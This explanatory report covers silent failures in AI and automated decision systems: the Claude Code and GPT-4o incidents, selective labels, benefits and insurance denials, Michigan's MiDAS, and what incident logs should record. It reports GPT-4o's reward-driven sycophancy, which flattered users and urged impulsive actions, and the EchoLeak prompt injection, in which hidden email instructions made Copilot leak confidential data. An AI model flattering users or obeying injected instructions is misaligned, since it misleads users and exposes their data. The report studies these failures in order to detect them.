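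Cherny replied that she had probably misread part of the data. Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's full reasoning, so the logs on users' computers no longer contained it, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that Claude was thinking less. His objection weakens her conclusions about how deeply Claude was thinking, but it does not explain the change from reading to editing, which she could observe in the tool calls.

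Anthropic's three changes do not explain everything in her report either, because she dated the decline from late February, before any of them. Cherny mentioned an earlier change, on 9 February, that let the model set the length of its own reasoning, but the postmortem does not list it as a cause.

Few other users could have made the same comparison, because it required logs from before the decline. The report's author still had them, but Claude Code deletes local logs after 20 days by default, according to a Hacker News commenter who claimed to have written the report.

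#### Complaints about the response

Anthropic began investigating in early March but did not publish its full explanation until 23 April. Meanwhile, Cherny defended the lower effort setting as a response to users' feedback and said the company had announced it. The explanations that Nolan reported on 14 April did not mention the caching bug, which Anthropic had fixed four days earlier. Some users said they felt "gaslit" because they had spent weeks wondering whether their own instructions were at fault. Kennedy said he was glad Anthropic was trying to address the problems, but that "a month to get this out is crummy". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a warning during an incident more than a detailed explanation weeks later.

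Many users also suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies ever degrading its models intentionally. All three changes were meant to reduce waiting or the amount of text the models processed, so they are consistent with both the users' suspicion and Anthropic's explanation. The caching bug saved no computing power, because it made the servers repeat work.

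### GPT-4o, April 2025

A sycophantic model tends to please the user at the expense of a truthful or useful answer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

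OpenAI had trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial separately.

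Before the release, the model did well in most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared tests instead of live users. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users to compare it with the old one. But some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. It released the update on the strength of the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

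The A/B test was also weak because the results it compared included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well on that measure.

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, was more sympathetic. He estimated that a company checks hundreds of signals before such a release, and noted that it is hard to tell what is wrong with an odd model and feels risky to rely on personal impressions. Some testers will also have doubts about many good updates, and in its account OpenAI did not indicate how often such doubts had been justified in the past.

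By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On 2 May it described the testers' doubts and admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

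### Comparing the three

| | Share affected | Operator's figures | First fault to repair | First fault to full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16%, plus two smaller bugs | Evaluations did not register the decline | 42 days on Anthropic's own platform | 43 days |
| Claude Code, 2026 | A different group of sessions for each change | Evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems | 47 days | 50 days |
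| GPT-4o, 2025 | All users of the updated model | Evaluations and A/B test mostly favourable | 5 days | 8 days |

OpenAI's update reached all of the model's users within two days, and the company recognised the problem within three. Each of Anthropic's faults affected only some users, so users gave conflicting reports. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the type of fault probably mattered too. A user can recognise flattery in a single reply, but a programmer may need an afternoon to realise that an agent has lost the reason for its edits to a file.

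To find the cause of its fault, Anthropic needed to link each poor answer to the server, software version and settings that had produced it. OpenAI could have recorded every GPT-4o reply and still missed the problem, because it was not scoring replies for sycophancy. Testing whether the model agreed with users who were plainly mistaken would have helped more than any additional log.

### How common are such faults?

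Both companies wrote these postmortems themselves and chose to publish them. The postmortems show that such faults occur, but not how often. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail. When its Haiku 4.5 model produced poor answers for about 20 hours in November 2025, the notice preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) mentioned "a small fraction of outputs" without giving a number or a cause. In a Hacker News comment in January 2026, a member of the Claude Code team acknowledged another fault, which had lasted two days.

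The number of complaints is not a reliable guide either, because users can perceive a decline that didn't happen or miss one that did. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* recalls that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse in 2023, and that the company denied having changed it significantly after release. In all three cases, many people were reading the answers and could object to bad ones. When Claude Code runs inside an automated process, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream", as a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out.

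## Why do wrong decisions often leave no mark in the record?

Programmers complained about Claude Code because they could see that its work had got worse. With many automated decisions, nobody is in a position to see a mistake. Every entry in the renter's trace correctly describes what the hypothetical benefits system did. More entries of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the log contains no ground truth, meaning a correct answer to check the decision against.

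### Outcomes that the decision itself hides

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) analysed this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, the ground truth for a case is called its label, and here the decision determines which cases get one. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes the same difficulty with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would miss a court date only if a judge releases that defendant. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child protection, where an agency observes the outcome only for the hotline calls that its staff decide to take further.

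Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, approves 8,000 and refuses 2,000. The table compares the bank's log with two scenarios for the people it refused.

| | In the log | If the model is good at spotting bad risks | If the people it refuses are no riskier than the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 7,600 | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Approved, defaulted | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | Unknown | 1,600 | 100 |
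| Refused, would have repaid | Unknown | 400 | 1,900 |
| Wrong decisions | At least 400 | 800 (8%) | 2,300 (23%) |

In the last column, the bank's decisions are no better than refusing 2,000 people at random. Its log would be the same either way, and the bank would report that 5% of its borrowers default.

Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid from approved applicants who look similar on paper can mislead an analyst, because human decision-makers often know things that the records do not contain, as Lakkaraju and colleagues argue. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same recorded income and debts. A loan officer approves the 600 who bring a convincing letter from an employer, and 5% of them default. The other 400 would have defaulted at a rate of 30%. If the letters are not logged, the analyst will assume 5% for everyone and conclude that the officer turned away 380 people who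 would have repaid, when the real number is 280. A model trained on the same log would predict 50 defaults among the 1,000 applicants and approve them all, but 150 would default.

Their own method, contraction, avoids this guesswork. It needs several decision-makers who differ in strictness but receive similar cases, for example because the office assigns them at random. If the most lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, the bank knows whether each of the 900 defaulted. The analyst removes the 100 of these that the model rates riskiest, then compares defaults among the remaining 800 with defaults among the 800 that a stricter officer approved from a similar 1,000. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, but it gives no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient officer refused. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points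 out that some kinds of applicant may never get a label, because everyone who decides such cases refuses them.

A fully automated rule removes one of these difficulties, because the benefits system uses only recorded information and no unrecorded letter can mislead the analyst. It worsens the other, because there are no lenient officers and the system refuses every claim that scores below 0.70. Its log therefore contains no paid claim with a score of 0.62 to compare with the renter's. Statisticians can still calculate a range of possible results from such data. To get a single figure, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) has to assume, among other things, that every kind of person has some chance of selection, and a fixed threshold violates that assumption.

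Refused benefit claims are easier to check than refused loans. The renter's tenancy agreement exists whether or not the system pays her, so an official who audits a random sample of refusals can find out whether each claim should have been paid. A bank would have to lend money to some refused applicants to find out whether they would have repaid it.

### Late outcomes and stand-in measures

Other outcomes do appear in the record, but late. A three-year loan can default in its last month. The renter who was refused on 3 March wins her appeal on 19 June, and by then more than 3,000 renters have lost their benefit because of the faulty form.

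The delay also makes recent decisions look better than they are. If the operator charts successful appeals by the month of the original decision, the latest months will show few, because most of their appeals are still waiting for a hearing. Counting only appeals that succeed within a fixed period, say 120 days after the refusal, removes this distortion, but the operator still has to wait until July to assess decisions made in March.

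Meanwhile, operators watch figures that are immediately available, such as the share of claims completed, the time each takes or the share approved. The invented system decided the renter's claim in one second, so her claim counts as a success for both completion and speed. The approval rate can mislead too. If the system approves 500 people it should refuse and refuses 500 it should approve, the rate is the same as it would be with no errors.

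Companies judge chatbots by similar proxies, such as the share of conversations that end without a request for a human. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that no component checked the chatbot's answers against the policy before passengers saw them. The failure became public because the passenger took Air Canada to a tribunal, which held the airline liable.

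### When a person repeats the machine's answer

When an official confirms a refusal, the log appears to show a second, independent opinion. But the opinion is independent only if the official had the information, time and freedom to disagree.

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, which flags claims whose diagnosis is not one Cigna accepts for the treatment. A company doctor then signs off the denials. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account, saying that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review happens after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. Customers sued in a federal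 court in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews had been adequate.

Timestamps can show that a doctor signed off on a denial too quickly to have reviewed it, but not whether the denial was wrong, since a doctor who reads nothing will still be right whenever the software is. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the software is also ambiguous, because the software may be accurate or the reviewers may be approving whatever it decides. To help tell these apart, an operator could insert some decisions it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

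### Appeals as a detector

Appeals and complaints bring in information from outside the system, often from the person who knows the facts best. But they reach the operator only if that person learns of the decision, suspects it is wrong, has the time and energy to challenge it, and expects to win. They also mainly reveal errors that disadvantage the person affected, because few people appeal against a payment that is too large.

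Medicare Advantage plans are the private alternative to the US government's Medicare, mainly for people over 65. For many services, doctors must get the insurer's permission in advance, known as prior authorization. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000.

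The appealed denials were not a random sample, so the 80.7% cannot simply be applied to all 4.1 million to conclude that about 3.3 million denials were wrong. An estimate from these data alone could be almost any number, depending on what one assumes about the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

| Assumption about denials nobody appealed | Share of all denials that would be overturned |
|---|---|
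| None would be overturned | 9.3% |
| Overturned half as often as appealed ones | 45% |
| Overturned as often as appealed ones | 80.7% |
| All would be overturned | 97.8% |

If patients and doctors pursue only their strongest cases, the answer lies between 9.3% and 80.7%. Some figures from the government's own Medicare programme fit this pattern. In 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. But the initial decisions on equipment may also have been worse. The assumption also fails if the people with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal or never understood the denial notice.

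Even the 9.3% figure measures overturned denials, which are not quite the same as wrong ones. A denial may be overturned because the original request lacked a document, as KFF notes, and an insurer may uphold a denial it should have overturned. Overturn rates in 2024 ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, and they partly reflect how each insurer handles appeals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the insurer to review appeals more carefully.

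KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the denials of non-urgent requests that people appealed in 2025. The apparent drop from 80.7% may be because the new figure covers a narrower set of insurers and requests. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate even the lower bound from these reports.

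Only some of the denials involve an algorithm, and the published data do not separate these from the rest, so neither set of figures is an error rate for algorithms.

If the 1,000 renters appealed as often as Medicare Advantage patients, the benefits office would receive about 115 appeals. Officials could correct those 115 decisions one at a time without realising that the errors shared a cause, or that the other 885 renters needed the same correction.

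### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) followed fixed rules that the agency had written and did not learn from data. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and describes each step of its process.

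MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If the claimant did not reply, MiDAS recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from claimants who said they had not meant to give false information. The software could not judge intent. Claimants then had 30 days to appeal before the agency demanded repayment with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If they did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

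Many discrepancies came from how the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. For example, someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the eight weeks without work. In May 2017, partway through its review of old cases, the agency attributed 72% of the reversals so far to this practice, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then, the US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to another shared cause, a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS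 often issued accusations without all the necessary information.

#### How people were notified

MiDAS posted many questionnaires to claimants' accounts on the benefits website. It searched claims from the previous six years, so many of the accused no longer received benefits and had no reason to log in. In another opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the system sometimes never sent the questionnaire.

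Teddy Broe missed his notices because he had stopped using his online account when his benefits ended, according to his complaint in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). Grant Bauserman appealed a $19,910 demand on time through the website, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It did not declare the finding void until September 2015, after reviewing the information he had submitted. Both men eventually got their money back.

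The log did not distinguish people who never saw the questionnaire from people who saw it and had no defence. Some records did contain signs of the difference. The post office returned several letters that the agency had sent to Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, while the agency was still collecting money from her. If the agency had compared returned letters and unopened messages with the cases in which it found against people for not replying, it could have seen how many of the accused had probably never received the accusation.

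#### What the log showed about human review

The log did show who had made each decision, since the word "batch" beside a stage meant that MiDAS had changed the status automatically. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, but the court found "batch" beside stage changes made within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A human name in the log did not guarantee an independent judgement, because staff could decide cases using the same rules as the software. The agency's consultants, CSG, had advised that examiners review the software's recommendations, but also suggested requiring a manager's approval to disagree with one, which would have made disagreeing more work than agreeing.

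#### Who noticed

Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. A much better fraud detector would produce such a rise, but so would one that accused innocent people. State officials credited MiDAS with saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015).

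People outside the agency saw the individual cases behind the total. Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, noticed the increase when the agency introduced the system, and he called it "robo-fraud". Lawyers, journalists and Congressman Sander Levin pressed for a review. The backlog of appeals, which included other kinds of dispute, was another warning. It peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. In 2016, state auditors criticised how the agency had explained the accusations to claimants.

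#### How many findings were wrong

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that an early review covered 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the automated system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%). The full review followed in August 2017, and the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for every fraud finding that nobody had appealed.

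| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% |

Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much they helped. In most of the reversed cases, "wrong" means only that the agency no longer believed the person had intended fraud. It still believed that the person had received too much money.

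The review makes it possible to test the shortcut of applying the error rate among appealed cases to all cases, which the Medicare Advantage figures do not permit. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. A state audit had found that judges affirmed fraud in 8% of appeals, and OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) presented this as a 92% error rate for the whole system. When officials examined the cases nobody had appealed, they reversed 70%. The shortcut exaggerated the problem but was much closer to the result than assuming that everyone who did not appeal was guilty. That was partly luck, since nobody could have known the reversal rate for unappealed cases without examining them.

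The agency refunded $20.8 million after the reviews, and in October 2022 the State of Michigan (2022) announced a further $20 million to settle a class action. The settlement excluded people whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015, because the state's Supreme Court had ruled their claims came too late. Two supervisors won immunity from a separate federal suit in 2023. The appeals court found that the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice before they lost any money, but did not decide whether that notice met constitutional standards (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

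### Thirty-six failures that became public

Bajaj calls it "evaluation blindness" when a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. The blindness is structural if no available signal could reveal the failure, and incidental if a check exists but nobody has installed it. Blindness to a wrongly refused loan is close to structural. Michigan's blindness to its unread questionnaires was incidental, because the agency could have checked whether people had opened them.

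Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' files, company postmortems and the press to estimate how common such failures are. In 19 of them (53%), no alert went off, and people discovered the failure only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
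| Integration, such as out-of-date reference documents | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced update | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation, such as a test that does not resemble real use | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |

The 53% describes this collection and is a poor estimate for AI systems in general. Evaluation failures count as silent by definition, and without them the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. With so few incidents in each group, one more case could change a median considerably. Bajaj classified the incidents alone. A second engineer checked 20 cases and agreed on the kind of failure in all of them, but did not check the labels for silence or the detection times.

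The detection times also look doubtful. Bajaj defines a silent failure as one discovered weeks to months later, yet the median detection time for safety and compliance failures, most of them silent, is three days. Some severity figures in the same table are impossible given the number of real incidents. They fit if the table mistakenly includes Bajaj's 14 invented composite incidents, and the medians may include them too.

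Selection distorts the collection in both directions. An outage that engineers repair within an hour rarely reaches a court or a newspaper, which makes silent failures look more common than they are. But undiscovered failures, which are the most silent and the slowest to detect, are missing from the collection.

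## What must a log contain for a failure to be traced later?

Once an appeal or an audit shows that a decision was wrong, an investigator must find out what caused the error and who else it affected. Both answers depend on what the system recorded at the time, because engineers may have updated the software since then, and the documents it used may have changed.

The benefits system's payslip fault, which causes about 2,900 extra wrong decisions among 5,000 claims a month, is a good test of whether a log contains enough to trace a failure. Suppose a hospital porter earns £1,040 every four weeks, which is £1,127 a month. A program called the payslip reader takes the amount and the pay period from a photograph of his payslip. Since an update to version 5.3, it has labelled four-weekly pay as fortnightly, so the system calculates his earnings as £2,253 a month and refuses his claim.

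### What each field reveals

The log should hold the input both as the claimant sent it and as the model received it. The porter's payslip alone would show nothing wrong, and the figure of £2,253 alone would suggest that he earns too much, so an investigator needs both to see the error. For a language model, the input includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier messages and any text that other software added or removed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, including the software around the model. It mentions a programming agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not see all the error messages. An investigator with only the agent's answers would probably blame the model.

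A log needs to record version numbers for every component and for prompts and settings. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a change in the system prompt. A log that identified only the model would have shown no change. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep a list of what changed in each version, because an investigator can't tell where to look from a version number alone.

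A log should record the experiment group for each request, because companies often try a change on some users first. If the benefits office had tried reader 5.3 on a tenth of claims, about 290 extra people would have received wrong decisions while similar people who applied the same day received the right ones. Without the experiment group in the log, these errors would look random. The log should also record the server, region and type of chip for the same reason. The requests that Anthropic misrouted in 2025 went to the right model on the wrong servers, so recording the model version would not have distinguished them from other requests.

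If a system looks things up, the log needs the exact version of each document it retrieved, and each tool call with its result or error. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that usually checks a customer's past orders but gives generic advice when the order system limits the agent's requests. The fault is visible in the tool's error message but not in the advice. Agents that keep notes between sessions can also act on a wrong note weeks after saving it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing an incident as the whole sequence of steps that led to it, which matters for long-running agents because of such delays. It also finds that existing legal provisions on logging name no specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

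The log should include the score and the threshold as well as the decision. If the threshold is 0.70 and a fault lowers every score by 0.05, the decision changes only for claims that should have scored between 0.70 and 0.75, but the drop is visible in all million scores. If someone changes the threshold instead, the scores stay the same, but the change is visible in the logged threshold.

When an official overrules the system, the log should keep the original result, the new one and the official's reason. Suppose officials notice the wrong pay period on 200 claims and correct them. A log that keeps only final decisions would make those claims look like successes and hide early signs of a problem with reader 5.3. Appeals and audit results arrive later, so each needs its own dated record with the claim number.

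The log should also record each case's chance of being selected for a check. Suppose officials check all 2,000 claims that a risk model flags and a random 1,000 of the other 998,000. They find 400 wrong decisions among the flagged claims and 20 among the rest. Pooling these gives an error rate of 14% (420 out of 3,000), which is too high because flagged claims were far more likely to be checked. Each unflagged claim had a 1 in 998 chance of being checked, so each one checked represents 998 claims. The better estimate is therefore 400 + (20 × 998) = 20,360 wrong decisions, or 2.0% of all claims. An analyst cannot make this correction if the log omits the selection chances. When a system chooses some actions at random, the log should record the chance of those too. For example, a bank that lends to a random 1 in 100 of the applicants it would normally refuse can estimate how the others would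 have repaid, provided it recorded which loans it made this way and with what chance.

Cases in which the system did nothing are the easiest to miss, because a log of actions has no entry for them. If 1,000,000 claims arrive and the system decides 999,700, the error rate leaves out the other 300, and those claimants never get a reply. The office handling the claims can find them by recording arrivals separately and comparing that list with the list of decisions. It should also record checks that found nothing, because otherwise an investigator cannot tell a claim that passed the fraud check from one that skipped it.

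### One good record and one poor one

Here are two possible records of the porter's claim.

| Field | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Trace 7c1e09; claim 733190; claimant code 58213 | Claim 733190 |
| Time | 9 April, 11:02:31 | 9 April |
| Original input | Copy of payslip: £1,040, four-weekly | "Payslip received" |
| Input to the model | £1,040, fortnightly; £2,253 a month | Not kept |
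| Versions | Payslip reader 5.3; model 12; rule 4 | Model 12 |
| Experiment group and server | No experiment; server 14 | Not kept |
| Tool call | Employer register: job confirmed | Not kept |
| Score, threshold, decision | 0.58; 0.70; refuse | Refuse |
| Human override | None | Not kept |
| Selection for random check | Chance 0.001; not selected | Not kept |
| Later outcome | Appeal succeeded, 2 July | In the appeals office's files, under another number |

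With the good record, an investigator who reviews the successful appeal compares the payslip with the reader's output and sees that "four-weekly" was recorded as "fortnightly". She then counts pay periods by reader version. Version 5.2 classified about 5,000 payslips a month as four-weekly and 20,000 as fortnightly, while version 5.3 has classified none as four-weekly and 25,000 as fortnightly. She runs version 5.2 on the stored copies of those 25,000 payslips to find the 5,000 that were misread, then scores those claims again. About 2,900 decisions change, and the office can write to the people affected without waiting for them to appeal.

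The poor record is accurate, but it shows only that model 12 refused a claim. The investigator can ask the porter for his payslip and correct his claim, but she cannot tell whether the payslip, the reader or the model was at fault. She also cannot list the other people paid every four weeks. To find them, the office would have to ask every refused claimant with a job to send a payslip again.

The server and experiment group fields did not help in this search, but nobody could have known in April which fields an investigator would need in July.

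### How identifiers join the records

The porter's claim passes through several programs, each with its own log. In distributed tracing, the first program creates a random trace number and sends it with its request to the next program, which passes it on in turn. Every program records the trace number in its log entries, along with the number of the step that called it, so an investigator can collect the entries and put them in order. If one program fails to pass the trace number on, the trace splits in two, and the investigator has to guess from the timestamps which halves belong together.

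Programs must also record the same information under the same names. OpenTelemetry publishes standard names, known as semantic conventions. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to language models. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which can differ. For example, a request for "gpt-4" might get an answer from "gpt-4-0613". Other fields identify the conversation, the response and each tool call.

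OpenTelemetry's tools should not record instructions, users' messages or the model's answers by default, because these are sensitive and often large. Recording retrieved documents and the content of tool calls is also optional. If the payslip reader used a language model and the office kept the default settings, its trace would show which model answered, how many tokens it used and how long it took, but not the pay period. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace, so that fewer people can read the content.

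OpenTelemetry's fields for a model call do not include the type of chip, a decision threshold, an official's override, the chance of selection or the result of an appeal. The benefits office would have to add these fields itself. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for feature flags, the switches that turn a change on for some users, and an operator could use those conventions to record the experiment group.

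The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were marked "Development" and had no official release. They cover agents' planning and tool use, as well as MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common way of connecting models to tools. They also specify how to carry a trace number across an MCP connection. An operator gets these records only if each program produces them. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway, a program through which a company sends all its model requests. He acknowledges that a gateway misses any planning, document retrieval and tool use that doesn't pass through it.

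Changing field names can also hide data. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tools not to switch to newer names by default, so two programs in one system may use different names for the same fact. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that such mismatches cause no error message. A chart that counts entries under the new name shows zero for a program that still uses the old one.

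### When several organisations hold the log

Suppose the benefits office buys its payslip reader from a vendor, which rents a language model from an AI company. The office records the claim and the decision, the vendor records the prompt and the reader's version, and the AI company records which server answered. If the AI company misroutes 1% of requests, the office sees scattered errors, the vendor sees no change in its software, and the AI company receives no complaints from claimants. To trace an error to its server, the office's log must contain the vendor's request number, and the vendor's log must contain the AI company's response number. All three must also have kept their records and be willing to share them.

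Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' accounts of such difficulties for NIST, the US standards institute, which published their report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250.) Staff took notes but did not record the sessions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

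Participants had difficulty logging across distributed infrastructure, partly because developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. For example, a model's developer does not know how people use it unless the companies that deploy it monitor its use and report back. Messages between agents also take time to arrive, so nobody can record the state of every agent at the same instant. Organisations that want to cooperate may be unable to, because logs can contain personal data that they may not legally share without consent, or details they have promised business customers to keep private. Many organisations also have little reason to cooperate, since the logs may reveal trade secrets or their own mistakes.

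Missing access can have a large effect. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. But NIST AI 800-4 consists mostly of remarks and excerpts, so it is better evidence that these obstacles exist than of how often they prevent people from tracing a failure.

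In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and published a description. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and reasoning, and the history of its defences.

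Sometimes no single organisation has the record needed to trace a failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a company deploying a model may not be able to monitor the context users supply. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for diagnostic information, as many software companies do after a crash.

### Fixed fields or free text?

Engineers like fixed fields because they can count and compare them. The investigator found the payslip fault by counting pay periods for each reader version, which would have been much harder if the reader had written a sentence about each payslip. Fixed fields also take up less space and are easier to strip of personal details.

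Their weakness is that somebody must choose them in advance. If the office had not thought to record the pay period, only the stored payslips would have shown it. Ezell and colleagues favour keeping complete inputs and outputs by default, alongside fixed details such as times and component numbers. But more text does not always help. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry's earlier conventions recorded every message as a separate event, so long conversations produced a great many entries that were "painful to query and correlate".

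For the benefits system, the best arrangement is probably fixed fields for versions, scores and decisions, with the original documents in a separate, restricted store. The drawback is that the office must keep and protect photographs of a million people's payslips.

### Should a log record ethnicity or disability?

Laws against discrimination protect attributes such as ethnicity, disability and age. If the system gets 6% of claims wrong for an ethnic group that submits 5% of them, and 2% for everyone else, the overall error rate is 2.2%. An office that does not know claimants' ethnicity cannot detect the difference. Leaving ethnicity out of the model does not prevent the problem, because the group may be more likely to have a trait the system handles badly, such as an unusual pay period.

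However, a leak could expose people to harm, claimants may fear that officials will use the answers against them, and developers may later be tempted to put the data into the model. Removing names only partly protects people. Research cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* found that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted to know who was using a system because the stakes differ for children and doctors, for instance, but Rao and colleagues say this is difficult to learn without capturing identifying information.

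An office could ask claimants to answer voluntarily and store the answers away from the log, linked by a code that only auditors can use. This reduces the risk, but the comparison is still difficult. Among 1,000 randomly checked claims, about 50 would come from the group in the example, with three errors instead of the one expected at the normal rate. The office would therefore have to check many more of the group's claims, and people who decline to answer may differ from those who do. The case for collecting the data is still strong for benefits, where someone wrongly refused can lose their home, but it is weaker for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

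### Is a model's written reasoning evidence?

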